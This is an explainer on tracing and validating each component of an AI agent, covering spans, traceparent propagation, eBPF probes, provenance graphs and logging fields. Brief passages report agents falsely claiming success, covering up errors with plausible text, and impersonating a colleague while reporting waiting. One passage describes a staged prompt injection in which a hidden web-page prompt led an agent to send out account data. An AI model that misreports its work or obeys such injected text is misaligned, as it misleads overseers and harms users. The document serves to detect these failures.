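# Monitoring, logging and validating each component of an AI agent

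## The parts of an agent and why its failures are hard to trace

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. An agent may search a database, read several documents, call a payment service and write an email before it stops, whereas a chatbot answers a question in one go. Businesses use agents in fields such as customer support and software development, and these agents sometimes fail. To fix a failure, engineers have to find out which part of the system caused it. They need records of what each part received and produced, and a way to judge whether the output was right.

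### Components and the loop that joins them

A component is a part of an agent with its own job. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups the capabilities of agents under four headings: tool calling, reasoning and acting, short- and long-term memory, and communication between agents. In a working system, these usually appear as a planner that breaks the task into smaller ones, a search module that fetches documents, a memory, and a set of tools, which are functions or outside services the agent can call. Some systems also have sub-agents that take on part of the task and report back. Short-term memory is text in the prompt, the input to the model. Long-term memory is kept in a separate store, where the agent looks things up when a step requires it.

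The harness is the ordinary program code around the model that runs everything else. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to add a feature to a large code repository, run the tests and submit the change for review. Stored project notes supply the context, and the harness orders the steps, validates outputs and manages failures.

The parts work in a loop. The harness assembles a prompt from the instructions, the history and any retrieved material. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call with its arguments. The harness runs the tool call, adds the result to the history and prompts the model again, until the model gives a final answer or the run hits a limit on time, money or steps. Because each result goes back into the prompt, a wrong result can become part of the input to every later step.

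### Steps, spans, traces and checks

A *step* is one action by one component, with its input and output. A *span* is the record of one timed operation, such as a model call or a tool call. A *trace* consists of all the spans of one run, linked so that a reader can follow their order and causes. A single step can produce several spans. For example, a document search may involve a model call that rewrites the query and then a database lookup. *Instrumentation* is the code, or set of probes, that produces spans, logs and measurements while the agent runs.

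Logging means keeping records. Monitoring means watching them, often as metrics (numbers aggregated over a period, such as an error rate), so that someone learns of a problem while it is still happening. Validation means checking a component's output against a stated requirement, during the run or after it. A system can look healthy on every monitor and still do the wrong thing. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, an introduction from an open-source project that sets common formats for such records, gives the example of a web shop that is up 100% of the time but doesn't always put the black shoes in the cart when a user clicks "Add to Cart". Uptime figures don't measure this, so someone has to check the cart's contents against what the user clicked.

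### A refund in six steps

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds, and a customer requests a refund on a $120 order. The shop's current policy allows refunds for 30 days after purchase, but the document store still contains an older version that allowed 60.

| Step | Component | What happens | Returned status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Plans to find the policy, check the order, decide, pay and reply | Success |
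| 2 | Search module | Retrieves the out-of-date policy, which allows 60 days | Success |
| 3 | Order tool | Reads the order, which is 45 days old | Success |
| 4 | Policy module | Compares 45 days with 60 and approves the refund | Success |
| 5 | Payment tool | Pays the customer $120 | Success |
| 6 | Message tool | Writes to the customer to confirm | Success |

The shop has paid out $120 against its own policy, but a log of status codes shows six successes. The mistake happened at step 2, although the search ran without error and returned an intact document about refunds. The policy module then correctly compared 45 with 60, using the number it had. If an accountant queries the payment a month later, an engineer who traces it back will find a valid approval based on that comparison. The engineer will see the problem only by comparing the retrieved policy with the current one, which is possible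 only if the trace kept the document's text, or at least its version.

Failures that stop a run are easier to trace. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) prints the log of a different refund workflow, in which a policy agent supplies a field called "reason" where the payment service expects a refund reason code. The service rejects the request with an error that names the missing field. The log lists the error under the agent that called the service, one step away from the policy agent that caused it, but the engineer at least has a line to start from.

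The same survey describes two failures that leave no such line. In the first, a medical scheduling agent should keep a patient's appointment until it has confirmed a new slot, but it cancels first and then finds no free slot. Every tool call returns a successful status, and nobody could find the error by examining any one call alone because it lies in the order of the calls. In the second, a reimbursement agent classifies a "sightseeing tour" as a conference activity and pays for it. Every span completes normally, and a trace that held only names and timings would not show the error because it lies in the content of a single decision.

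### How agents differ from ordinary software

An agent may take a different route each time it gets the same input, whereas conventional software mostly does the same thing. On τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of customer-service tasks, agents in one domain had less than a 25% chance of getting the same task right in all eight attempts, according to *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026). Models have improved a good deal since then, but a failed task may still succeed when an engineer re-runs it, which leaves the trace of the original run as the only evidence of what went wrong.

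Retries become riskier for the same reason. Payment services commonly guard against double payment by ignoring a second request that carries the same key as the first. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that an agent's model generates the request again for each retry, so the retry may differ from the original and a key derived from the original may not match it. The refund agent could then pay the $120 twice.

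Their paper also points out that much of an agent's state is natural language, such as plans, summaries, notes and retrieved passages. A conventional program might store a balance as a number in a fixed field, and an integrity check can confirm that the number is intact. A passage of text can be intact and still wrong, as with the 60-day policy, because its correctness depends on where it came from and what it means. A summary can also turn "not checked" into "verified", which changes the meaning without any sign of damage.

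Many of the errors that harm agents raise no exception, the signal that stops an ordinary program unless some code handles the problem. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent deliberately altered queries to commercial web services from 27 vendors. One people-search service returned 28,417 records for vice presidents at companies within a certain size range when the query used the vendor's own spellings. It returned zero when "vice_president" replaced "vp". When a hyphen replaced the comma in the size range, the server discarded the filter and returned 160,884 records, the same number as with no size range. All these responses carried status 200, the web's code for success.

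When a service stated its rules only in prose, 44 of 61 altered queries failed silently, whereas all 111 returned an explicit error when the rules were machine-readable. In full agent runs, the models noticed the silent failure in 12% of cases, and in 41% they wrongly told the user that there was nothing to find. All the services came through one intermediary, Monid, with which the authors are affiliated, so these rates may not apply to other web services. But the difference between prose and machine-readable rules is large enough to take seriously.

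An engineer also can't rely on the agent's own account of a run. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for a claim of completion that the state of the system contradicts. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, false success made up 75.8% of failures among agents that give an explicit completion signal. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal-assistant system in which the model turned errors into fluent, plausible text for the user. This is only one system, but it was unusually well tested, with 4,286 unit tests (automatic checks on small pieces of code) and 827 governance checks. In an audit of 15 incidents, Wu found that the governance checks had prevented none of them beforehand, though they were good at blocking repeats.

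### How small error rates add up

If an agent needs N steps, each correct with probability p, and the steps are independent, then the probability that all of them are correct is pᴺ. For 30 steps at 98% each:

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

So about 55% of runs would have no errors, and the other 45% would fail if the agent could not recover from its mistakes. At the same per-step reliability, the error-free share would be 89% for six steps, the length of the refund run, and 13% for a hundred steps. For 90% of 30-step runs to succeed, each step would have to be about 99.65% reliable.

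Real agents do not meet either assumption. Their errors depend on one another, so a wrong policy at step 2 makes a wrong approval at step 4 very likely. With dependent errors and an overall success rate of 98% at every step, the share of error-free runs can lie anywhere between 40%, if no run contains more than one error, and 98%, if all the errors fall in the same few runs. Dependence can push the true figure well above or below pᴺ, as the dependability paper by Wang and colleagues says. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) calls the formula an upper bound in practice, which is too strong.

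Measured success rates also fall both above and below the formula's predictions. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the model Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 0.758⁴, or 33.0%, but the model completed 22.2%. The paper attributes the shortfall to positive correlation between errors, but if the error rate had stayed constant, such correlation would have raised the success rate. The model must have done worse on the later parts of the long tasks than on the short tasks, perhaps because early mistakes spoiled those parts or because they were harder. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found such a decline directly, with average accuracy per step falling from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last. Yet the ten models in *Beyond pass@1* averaged 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, for which the formula would have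 predicted only about 34%.

An agent that can recover from mistakes can do better than the formula predicts, because the formula assumes no recovery. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, about 60% survive. These probabilities are invented, but the size of the gap is a good reason to catch errors soon after they happen.

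### Early faults and late symptoms

In practice, people tend to catch faults late. For the same paper, Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, 88 of them from a public collection called Who&When. In those 88, the fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom appeared a median of 67% of the run's length later. In 72% of all 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model did the annotation, and Wang and colleagues report no check of its agreement with human annotators, so the exact percentages are provisional.

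In one reported run in a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Anyone who read only the last 80 turns would see an agent waiting for an unresponsive colleague, because the agent's mistakes came earlier.

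*Failure attribution* means identifying the component and the step responsible for a failed run. The *decisive step* is the one an analyst blames for the failure, although researchers use competing tests to identify it. Step 2 is the natural candidate in the refund example. Finding it among six steps takes minutes, but a run may contain hundreds. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that tracing runs of that length by hand is prohibitively expensive.

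### From web services to agents

Engineers had a version of this problem well before language-model agents existed. A single Google search could involve thousands of machines and many services, each built by a different team. An engineer might know that searches were slow but be unable to guess which service was at fault. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the tracing system that Google had by then run for over two years. Dapper built on earlier systems such as Magpie and X-Trace. It recorded each unit of work as a span, with an identifier for the span and one for its parent. All the spans of one request shared a trace identifier, so software could reassemble them as a tree. The team put the instrumentation into a few shared libraries, so most application programmers had no extra work to do. They also kept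 only a sample of traces, and found that one request in thousands was enough for many purposes.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* apply this structure to agents and give standard names to operations such as invoking an agent, executing a tool and retrieving documents. In April 2026 the conventions were still in "Development" status, but adoption has gone ahead. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began offering OpenTelemetry trace export in public beta that October. Instrumenting each new agent framework still takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation* (2026). The project has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing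 the result.

Dapper was designed to store the names of calls but not their contents, because the contents might include information that engineers had no authority to see. OpenTelemetry's conventions also leave out the messages to the model unless a developer opts in. Names and timings help a lot in finding a slow server, but they would not reveal the error in the refund example, since the span for step 2 could look the same whether the search returned the 30-day policy or the 60-day one.

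## How events are captured and linked into one trace

Before an engineer can trace the refund back to step 2, software has to record each of the six steps and link the records. The recording code can run inside the agent, or outside it at a point that the agent's requests have to pass through. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the published systems and found that most record from inside and few combine both methods.

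### Instrumentation inside the agent

The basic tool for capturing events is a wrapper, a function that takes the place of another function, calls it, and records its inputs and outputs. In Python, a programmer can apply a wrapper by writing a short label, called a decorator, above the function's definition. Many agent frameworks also offer callbacks, which are functions that the developer supplies and the framework runs at set moments, such as before each tool call.

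AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, describe a Python package that wraps an agent's public methods while the program is running. Each time the agent calls one of these methods, the wrapper goes through five steps:

1. It takes over the current trace identifier, or creates a new one, and gives the call its own span identifier.
2. It writes a "start" event with the method's name and a summary of its arguments.
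3. It notes the time and runs the original method.
4. If the result contains a marked section of model reasoning, it moves that text into a separate event.
5. It writes a "complete" event with the duration and a summary of the result. If the method raised an exception, it writes an "error" event instead and raises the exception again.

AgentTrace also patches common libraries for web requests, databases and caches, so calls to them produce spans without the developer writing any logging code. In the refund run, an engineer could follow the search from the method call down to the database query. But the log would hold only a summary of what the method returned, so the 60-day policy might not appear in it.

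Step 4 can change the agent's behaviour because the wrapper passes on the reply without the reasoning text. Any later code that reads that text will receive different input when the instrumentation is on, so a team should test the agent with it on and off. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the overhead as low but report no measurements.

A wrapper records only the functions it wraps. In AgentTrace, a private helper that discards a search result leaves no event of its own. The programs that an agent launches are a larger gap. *AgentLens* (Hong, 2026) ran ten agent frameworks on the same 11 coding tasks and counted how many programs started during each tool call. The average was 3.0 in CAMEL and 117.2 in MetaGPT. A single tool span in MetaGPT can therefore represent more than a hundred program launches, any of which might have read the wrong file.

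Internal instrumentation also breaks when the agent's code doesn't work the way the instrumentation requires. The blog post *Monitoring Claude AI Agents* describes installing a library that records model calls by intercepting web requests. The program compiled and ran without errors, but the monitoring service showed nothing. The library supported Anthropic's ordinary client, which sends web requests directly, but not Anthropic's Agent SDK, which works differently. Callbacks are less fragile because the framework maintains them, but they tie the tracing to that framework. *ClawTrace* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses eight callbacks, covering the start and end of sessions, model calls, tool calls and sub-agents, and tests the full system on only one framework, OpenClaw.

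### Interception at a boundary

A gateway is a server between the agent and the services it uses, and it can record every request sent through it. It works with any framework, as long as the agent routes its traffic through the gateway. Some gateways handle calls to models, and others handle calls to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting model-based applications to tools and data. IBM's ContextForge is an MCP gateway, and IBM's *OpenTelemetry Integration* lists spans for each incoming request, each MCP operation and each plug-in that runs.

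For the refund run, a model gateway would record the prompt containing the 60-day policy if the policy module used a model. If the module was ordinary code that compared two numbers, no gateway would record the comparison. A gateway also doesn't record commands the agent runs on its own machine or requests that go directly to a service.

Probes in the operating system can fill some of these gaps. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Some probes attach to the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic, and copy prompts and replies in readable form. Others record when the agent, or any program it has launched, starts a process, opens a file or connects to the network. A filter in the kernel discards events from unrelated processes.

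These two streams of events share no identifier, so AgentSight has to infer which reply led to which action. It checks whether the process descends from the agent, whether the action came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply, and whether the same text, such as a file name, appears in both. The time windows overlap when an agent runs several tools at once, and they miss a command that starts two seconds after the reply. Zheng and colleagues' claim that these signals "definitively establish" causes is therefore too strong.

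The method worked in a test with a staged attack. An agent had to build a program whose instructions pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt, which made the agent send the system's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events, merged them into 37, and passed those to a second model, which flagged the run as a likely attack. This was a single case study, and the paper gives no rate of missed attacks or false alarms.

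Zheng and colleagues also measured how much the probes slowed down Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on one server. The slowdown was 3.4% when the agent explored a code repository, 4.9% when it wrote code and 0.4% when it compiled a project, for an average of 2.9%. They ran each task only three times with the probes and three times without, and don't report how much the results varied between runs. Since a model's response time varies from run to run, differences of a few percent could be partly noise.

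The probes need administrator rights and a Linux machine. Some programs, including Claude Code, carry their own copy of the encryption library, so a probe on the system's copy captures nothing from them. According to eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight* documentation, the tool now looks for the copy inside agents that it launches. The probes produce no model events for the code editor Cursor, so AgentSight reads the editor's session files instead. The probes also can't record a decision that touches no file, network connection or other process. A team that needs to record both the agent's decisions and their effects on the machine will have to combine probes with instrumentation inside the agent.

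### Trace identifiers and the traceparent header

As in Google's Dapper, each span carries identifiers for the trace, for itself and for its parent, the span that started it. Within one program, the tracing library tracks the current span and fills in the parent automatically. When a component calls another program, it has to send these identifiers, called the *trace context*, along with the call.

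W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, defines a web header for this purpose called `traceparent`. Its sample value is:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | `00` | Version of the header format |
| Trace identifier | `0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c` | The run as a whole |
| Parent identifier | `b7ad6b7169203331` | The span that sent the request |
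| Flags | `01` | The sender may have recorded this trace |

A service that receives this header keeps the trace identifier and stores `b7ad6b7169203331` as the parent of its own span. It then creates an identifier for that span, for example `00f067aa0ba902b7`. If it calls a further service, it sends the header again with its own identifier in the parent field:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

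The spans can reach the database in any order and from different machines. Software rebuilds the tree by matching each parent identifier to a span identifier.

If the header is missing or malformed, the receiving service starts a new trace. Even capital letters in an identifier make the header invalid. Nobody gets an error message, and the database stores two traces that both look complete.

Many MCP tools run as local programs that exchange text messages with the agent, so there is no web header to carry the trace context. A final proposal by the Model Context Protocol project puts it in a field of the message called `_meta`, under the plain name `traceparent`. A sender that used `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent` instead would break the link with a receiver that checks for the plain name. Support still varies. Langfuse, a maker of tracing software, warns that MCP clients and servers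 produce separate traces by default. The Ruby toolkit described in Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* passes the values through, but the developer has to connect them to a tracing library. Version 2 of the Python package passes on the context natively, according to Strands Agents, an agent framework.

### The refund run as a tree

With short numbers in place of the long identifiers, a trace of the refund run might look like this:

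```
Refund request                      span 1   no parent
├─ Step 1: plan                     span 2   parent 1
├─ Step 2: find the policy          span 3   parent 1
│  ├─ rewrite the query (model)     span 4   parent 3
│  └─ look up the document          span 5   parent 3
├─ Step 3: read the order           span 6   parent 1
├─ Step 4: decide on the refund     span 7   parent 1
├─ Step 5: pay $120                 span 8   parent 1
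│  └─ transfer (payment service)    span 9   parent 8
└─ Step 6: write to the customer    span 10  parent 1
```

The payment service recorded span 9 on its own machine. The span belongs to this tree because the payment tool sent a `traceparent` header containing the identifier of span 8.

In this tree, an operation's parent is the operation that started it. Step 4 used the document that step 2 found, but step 2 did not start step 4. Both steps are children of the root, with no line between them, so the tree alone doesn't show where the number 60 came from.

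### Sub-agents and subprocesses in Anthropic's Agent SDK

Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on Claude, is a well-documented example of passing trace context from one program to another. According to Anthropic's guide, the SDK launches Claude Code as a separate process, which makes the model calls and does all the tracing. Tracing is still in beta, and developers have to turn it on.

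If the developer's application has an active span when it starts the agent, the toolkit writes the trace context into an environment variable called `TRACEPARENT`. An environment variable is a named value that a program receives when it starts. Claude Code reads the value and attaches its own spans to the application's trace. When the agent starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent's spans go under the tool call that launched it. If either of them runs a script, the script receives `TRACEPARENT` as well. A simplified trace looks like this:

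```
Application: handle refund request
└─ claude_code.interaction
   ├─ claude_code.llm_request
   └─ claude_code.tool                      (starts a sub-agent)
      ├─ claude_code.llm_request            (by the sub-agent)
      └─ claude_code.tool                   (by the sub-agent)
         ├─ claude_code.tool.blocked_on_user
         └─ claude_code.tool.execution
            └─ spans from a script
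```

The script may still be missing from the trace. According to Anthropic's monitoring reference, scripts inherit the trace context but not the settings that specify where to send spans. The developer has to supply those settings in the command that runs the script.

A gateway can also break the links between events in a trace. Some proxies reject headers they don't recognise, so Claude Code by default stops passing on the trace context when its model requests go to a custom address. A team that adds a model gateway to record more may therefore lose links it already had, until it sets `CLAUDE_CODE_PROPAGATE_TRACEPARENT=1`. The same setting controls the variable for scripts.

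Other processes on the machine may be able to read environment variables, and OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers* advises against using them for sensitive information. A trace identifier is a random number that reveals little, but developers can attach other values to the context, such as a customer's name.

Other systems link sub-agents differently, or not at all. ClawTrace keeps a table that maps each sub-agent's session to the span that started it. LangChain's wrapper for Claude Managed Agents, which run on Anthropic's servers, traces only top-level events because sub-agents report through a separate stream. The trace export that Smith describes also covers Managed Agents and may make such wrappers less necessary.

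### Where the chain breaks

Parent and child spans fit best when one component calls another and waits for the answer. Agents often work in other ways.

One of these is a queue, which holds a message until another component is ready for it. The receiver may start minutes after the sender has finished, when there is no open call to carry the context, so the sender has to put the context in the message. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that does this. It records one span when an agent sends a message and another when a second agent receives it, which also shows how long the message waited. Without such a link, engineers have to join the records by hand. In the system described in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026), five agents each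 write their own log, and following a request means combining the logs of every agent it reached.

A pause for human approval causes a similar break. DZone, a website for developers, describes a tool call that stops for a person's confirmation and resumes in a different web request, possibly on a different machine. Claude Code handles one such case by saving the trace context when a tool call is deferred, so the resumed call joins the earlier trace.

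Parallel work can split a trace. Tracing libraries usually store the current span separately for each thread or task, and a new thread may start without one unless the code copies it over. The new thread's spans then become separate traces. Merging parallel results is also hard to record because a span has only one parent. If an agent runs three searches at once and a later step merges the results, that step depends on all three. For such cases, OpenTelemetry's format allows *span links*, which are references from one span to others that are not its parent.

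When another company runs one of the agents, it may deliberately start a new trace instead of continuing the customer's. W3C's standard allows this, and W3C warns that a public service which accepts every incoming trace identifier lets an attacker forge identifiers or run up its tracing bill. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), a paper on tracking the costs of agents, describes calls through MCP and A2A (a protocol for communication between agents) as the points where identifiers must be preserved. Even if the other company keeps the identifier, it will normally store its spans in its own database. The customer can still record the request it sent, the reply it got, and any identifier that came back. Claude Code, for example, stores the trace identifier in replies from Anthropic's servers as a span link.

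A trace with no missing links may still not show who authorised an action. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) cites research showing that different assignments of authority between agents can produce identical traces. If the refund agent and a fraud-checking agent can both instruct the payment tool, the tool's span might look the same whichever of them had permission to approve the payment, so the delegation needs to be recorded separately.

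Long-term memory is the hardest to trace because no call connects the run that writes a note to the run that reads it. Suppose the refund agent saves the incorrect note "refunds allowed for 60 days" in March, and another run uses it in June. The June trace shows a successful memory lookup, but the mistake is in the March trace. To connect the two, the agent can store the March run's trace and span identifiers with the note, and the June run can add them as a span link. The link is useful only if the March trace still exists, so the memory should also keep the note's source, such as the policy document and its version.

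### What provenance graphs add

A provenance graph records which data each operation used and produced, so it includes the connection between steps 2 and 4 that the refund tree lacks. The W3C's PROV standard describes provenance in terms of entities (pieces of data), activities (which use or generate entities), and agents (the people or software responsible).

Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extended this standard to AI agents. Their model adds items for tool runs, model calls, prompts and replies. A decorator on each tool records its inputs and outputs, and a wrapper around the model records the prompt, the reply and the model's settings. Part of the refund run would look like this, with arrows pointing from data to the operations that used it and from operations to the data they produced:

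```
policy, 60-day version ──┐
                         ├─> decide on the refund ──> approval ──> pay $120
order, 45 days old ──────┘
```

An engineer can follow the arrows back from the payment to the old policy, or forward from the old policy to every other approval that used it. The forward search gives the shop a list of refunds to check. With separate trace trees, the engineer can't find those other approvals unless the spans also record which document each run used.

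Souza and colleagues designed the system for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors collect data on each layer, a physics model predicts the results of possible settings, and an agent chooses the settings for the next layer. Each decision feeds into the next, so a bad choice can affect the rest of the print. Their five sample queries include finding the prompt that led to a surprising decision and tracing faulty data to its origin and to the results it affected. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still in development, so they ran the queries on a workflow that imitated the real one. They did not measure the graph's accuracy or overhead.

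Even when the graph works as intended, it doesn't show which inputs changed an answer. If a prompt contains ten documents, the graph shows only that the model call used all ten. It also has no arrow for data that moves through a function without a decorator. A team without the resources to build a full graph could get much of the benefit by giving each document, memory note and tool result a stable identifier, and listing the identifiers each step used in that step's span.

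### How records disappear unnoticed

Tracing software usually lets the agent carry on if tracing fails, because losing a log entry does less harm than interrupting the agent's work, such as a sale in an online shop. However, a trace can then look complete even when events are missing.

With Anthropic's Agent SDK, if the server that collects the spans is unreachable or rejects them, Claude Code by default drops the data and the application gets no error. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_OTEL_DIAG_STDERR=1` makes the errors visible in recent versions. Claude Code also holds spans in memory and sends them every five seconds. When it shuts down normally, it tries to send the rest but stops after a short timeout. If something kills the process, the unsent spans are lost. Because these are the latest spans, a crash tends to erase the records closest to its cause.

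OpenTelemetry's Go library (*batch_span_processor.go*) queues up to 2,048 spans by default and drops spans if the queue fills up. A busy agent is most likely to fill the queue when the collecting server is slow, which may be during the outage engineers later want to investigate. ClawTrace sends its events when the agent shuts down, so it could lose much more than five seconds of data in a crash.

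Small configuration mistakes can have the same effect. In the TypeScript version of the Agent SDK, environment variables that a developer passes to the agent replace all the inherited ones, whereas the Python version merges the two sets. A TypeScript developer who passes only a new service name will switch off tracing that someone had configured on the server.

Some gaps affect failures more than successes. Claude Code can record a tool's output if the developer allows it, but it writes the output event only after the tool returns successfully. An engineer who searches the recorded outputs for error messages would therefore miss calls that raised an error, and should also check the status of the execution spans.

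### Testing whether a trace is complete

A simple way to test the tracing is to run the refund example after every release and count the spans, since it should produce ten in one trace. For Claude Code, Anthropic suggests a more basic check, starting a session and confirming that the session-count metric reaches the database. This shows that the connection works, but not that every component is sending data.

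A program can also check that every stored trace has one root and that each parent identifier matches an existing span. A missing parent means that a span was lost or arrived late. Extra roots suggest that some component failed to pass on the context. These checks won't detect a component that never produced any spans, because the remaining tree will still be well formed.

To find that kind of gap, the team needs a count from a source that doesn't depend on the agent's tracing. For example, the shop can compare the payment provider's list of refunds with the payment spans for the same day. If the provider lists 500 refunds and the traces contain 480, 20 refunds either are missing from the traces or did not come from the agent. The team can similarly check model calls against the model provider's bill, and use eBPF probes to count the programs the agent launched.

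The team should also cause failures deliberately. The llmmas-otel tool can drop or delay messages between agents and make tools time out or return malformed replies. It marks the affected span with the type of fault, so a tester can check that the span arrived. After a dropped message, for example, the trace should contain a marked send span and no matching receive span.

Seyedghorban and colleagues used the tool to measure delays, not the completeness of traces. They added a one-second delay to one model call in ChatDev, a group of agents that write software together, and ran 30 tasks five times each. The runs took longer by a mean of 48 seconds and a median of 14. The pause gives the model no new information, so much of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs. This makes run time a poor test, and the presence or absence of a particular span is a clearer signal.

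Finally, the team can test the tracing itself by blocking the connection to the collecting server during one run and killing the agent halfway through another. Comparing the stored spans with a simple local log of the steps will show how much data each failure loses. Sending spans more often reduces the loss after a kill. For normal exits, OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* specification defines a command that sends all waiting spans at once, and recommends that the shutdown command report whether it succeeded, failed or timed out. An agent could also call the send command just before making a payment, so that a crash during the payment would not erase the record of the steps that led to it.

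## What to record for each component

Even a complete and correctly linked trace of the refund run may not show the mistake if its spans record only names, timings and status codes. The span for the document lookup also has to record the search's inputs and outputs.

When a component gives a wrong output, it has either made a mistake or correctly processed a wrong input, as the policy module did when it compared 45 days with 60. An engineer who sees only the output can't tell which. If the input is recorded too, the engineer can quickly rule out the policy module and check the search that ran before it.

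### Fields for each component

Ideally, a team would record the following:

| Component or event | Input | Output | Versions and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | Full prompt as sent, with instructions, history and tool definitions | Full reply, tool calls requested, reason for stopping | Model requested, model that answered, settings, token counts |
| Planner | Goal and the facts available | Plan, and each later revision | Plan version, reason for each revision |
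| Retrieval | Query as received and as rewritten, filters | Identifier, version, rank and score of each document, text passed on | Version of the search index |
| Memory read | Query or key | Notes returned, with identifiers | Run that wrote each note, date |
| Memory write | Source of the note | Old text and new text | Run and step that wrote it |
| Tool call | Exact arguments | Raw result, status, error message, text passed to the model | Tool version, retry number |
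| Handoff | Task and context as sent | Reply as received | Sender, receiver, limits on the receiver's authority |
| Permission | Action requested, and for whom | Allowed or refused | Rule applied, and its version |
| Human approval | The request as the person saw it | The person's answer and any edits | Who answered, when, and for which action |
| Whole run | User's request | Final answer and known outcome | Versions of code and prompts, tool list, limits, logging settings |

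No published standard requires all of these fields, and an agent without memory or sub-agents needs only some of the rows. Prompts and results often contain personal data, so a team may have to redact parts of them.

For each model call, the log should hold the exact text the model received. A saved template won't always reproduce that text, because the harness assembles a new prompt for each call and may drop old messages or replace them with a summary. The log should also record both the model name requested and the version that answered, since a request for `gpt-4` may be answered by `gpt-4-0613`. If the provider later points `gpt-4` at a newer version, the agent's behaviour can change even if its code hasn't, and only the second name will show why. The log should include the reply as well, because the same settings may not produce it again. Even a fixed seed, a number that controls the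 model's random choices, only makes the same reply more likely.

Often an agent has no separate planning program, and its plan is just a passage in a model's reply. Copying the plan into its own field with a version number makes it possible to record which version each later step used. If the agent revises its plan after a failed search, an engineer can then see whether a later step still used the old one.

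For each tool call, the log should hold both the raw result and the text added to the prompt, because the harness may shorten a long result. Suppose a payment service returns a long response with a warning near the end. If the warning is only in the raw result, the harness removed it. If it is in both copies, the model received the warning but didn't act on it. Handoffs between agents can lose information in the same way, so the log should hold both the sender's message and the prompt that the receiving agent got.

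Permissions and approvals need separate records. A permission is a rule that code applies, such as "the refund agent may pay up to $200". An approval is one person's answer to one request. The approval record should identify the exact action, because an agent that asks to refund $120 and then changes the amount to $1,200 does not have approval for the larger refund.

The configuration can be stored once per run. A new prompt template or a missing tool can cause failures that an engineer can't trace to any single step, but can find by comparing the configurations of failed runs with those of earlier successful ones.

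### The retrieval record in the refund run

A full record of the document lookup in the refund run might look like this:

```
{
  "span": 5,
  "parent": 3,
  "operation": "look up the document",
  "query_received": "What is the shop's refund policy?",
  "query_sent": "refund policy time limit",
  "index_version": "2026-12-01",
  "results": [
    {
      "rank": 1,
      "document_id": "refund-policy",
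      "document_version": 3,
      "replaced_on": "2026-06-01",
      "score": 0.91,
      "text": "Refunds are available for 60 days after purchase.",
      "text_hash": "9f2c..."
    },
    {
      "rank": 2,
      "document_id": "refund-policy",
      "document_version": 4,
      "replaced_on": null,
      "score": 0.89,
      "text": "Refunds are available for 30 days after purchase.",
      "text_hash": "41ab..."
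    }
  ],
  "passed_on": ["refund-policy, version 3"],
  "status": "success"
}
```

The `document_version` field shows that the search passed on version 3 of the policy when version 4 was current, and `replaced_on` confirms that version 3 was already out of date. Most of the other fields give no hint of a problem. Both versions have the same `document_id`, the old one has the higher score, and the status is "success". The text contains the number 60, but only a reader who knows the current rule would notice that it is wrong.

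The second result shows that the current policy, version 4, was in the store but scored 0.02 lower than the old one, so the shop should remove replaced documents or filter them out of searches. If version 4 were missing from the results, the engineer would have to check whether anyone had added it to the store. With a log that kept only the top result, the engineer could not tell these two cases apart.

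The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the text. If somebody edits the policy without changing its version number, the hash still changes. The hash also lets the team store a long document once and refer to it from thousands of traces, as long as nobody deletes the stored copy.

### How much complete records help

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much the recorded fields help in finding a fault. They built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs, from 380 runs of three systems:

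| System | How it works | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Captain-Agent | Assembles a new team of agents for each task | 85 |
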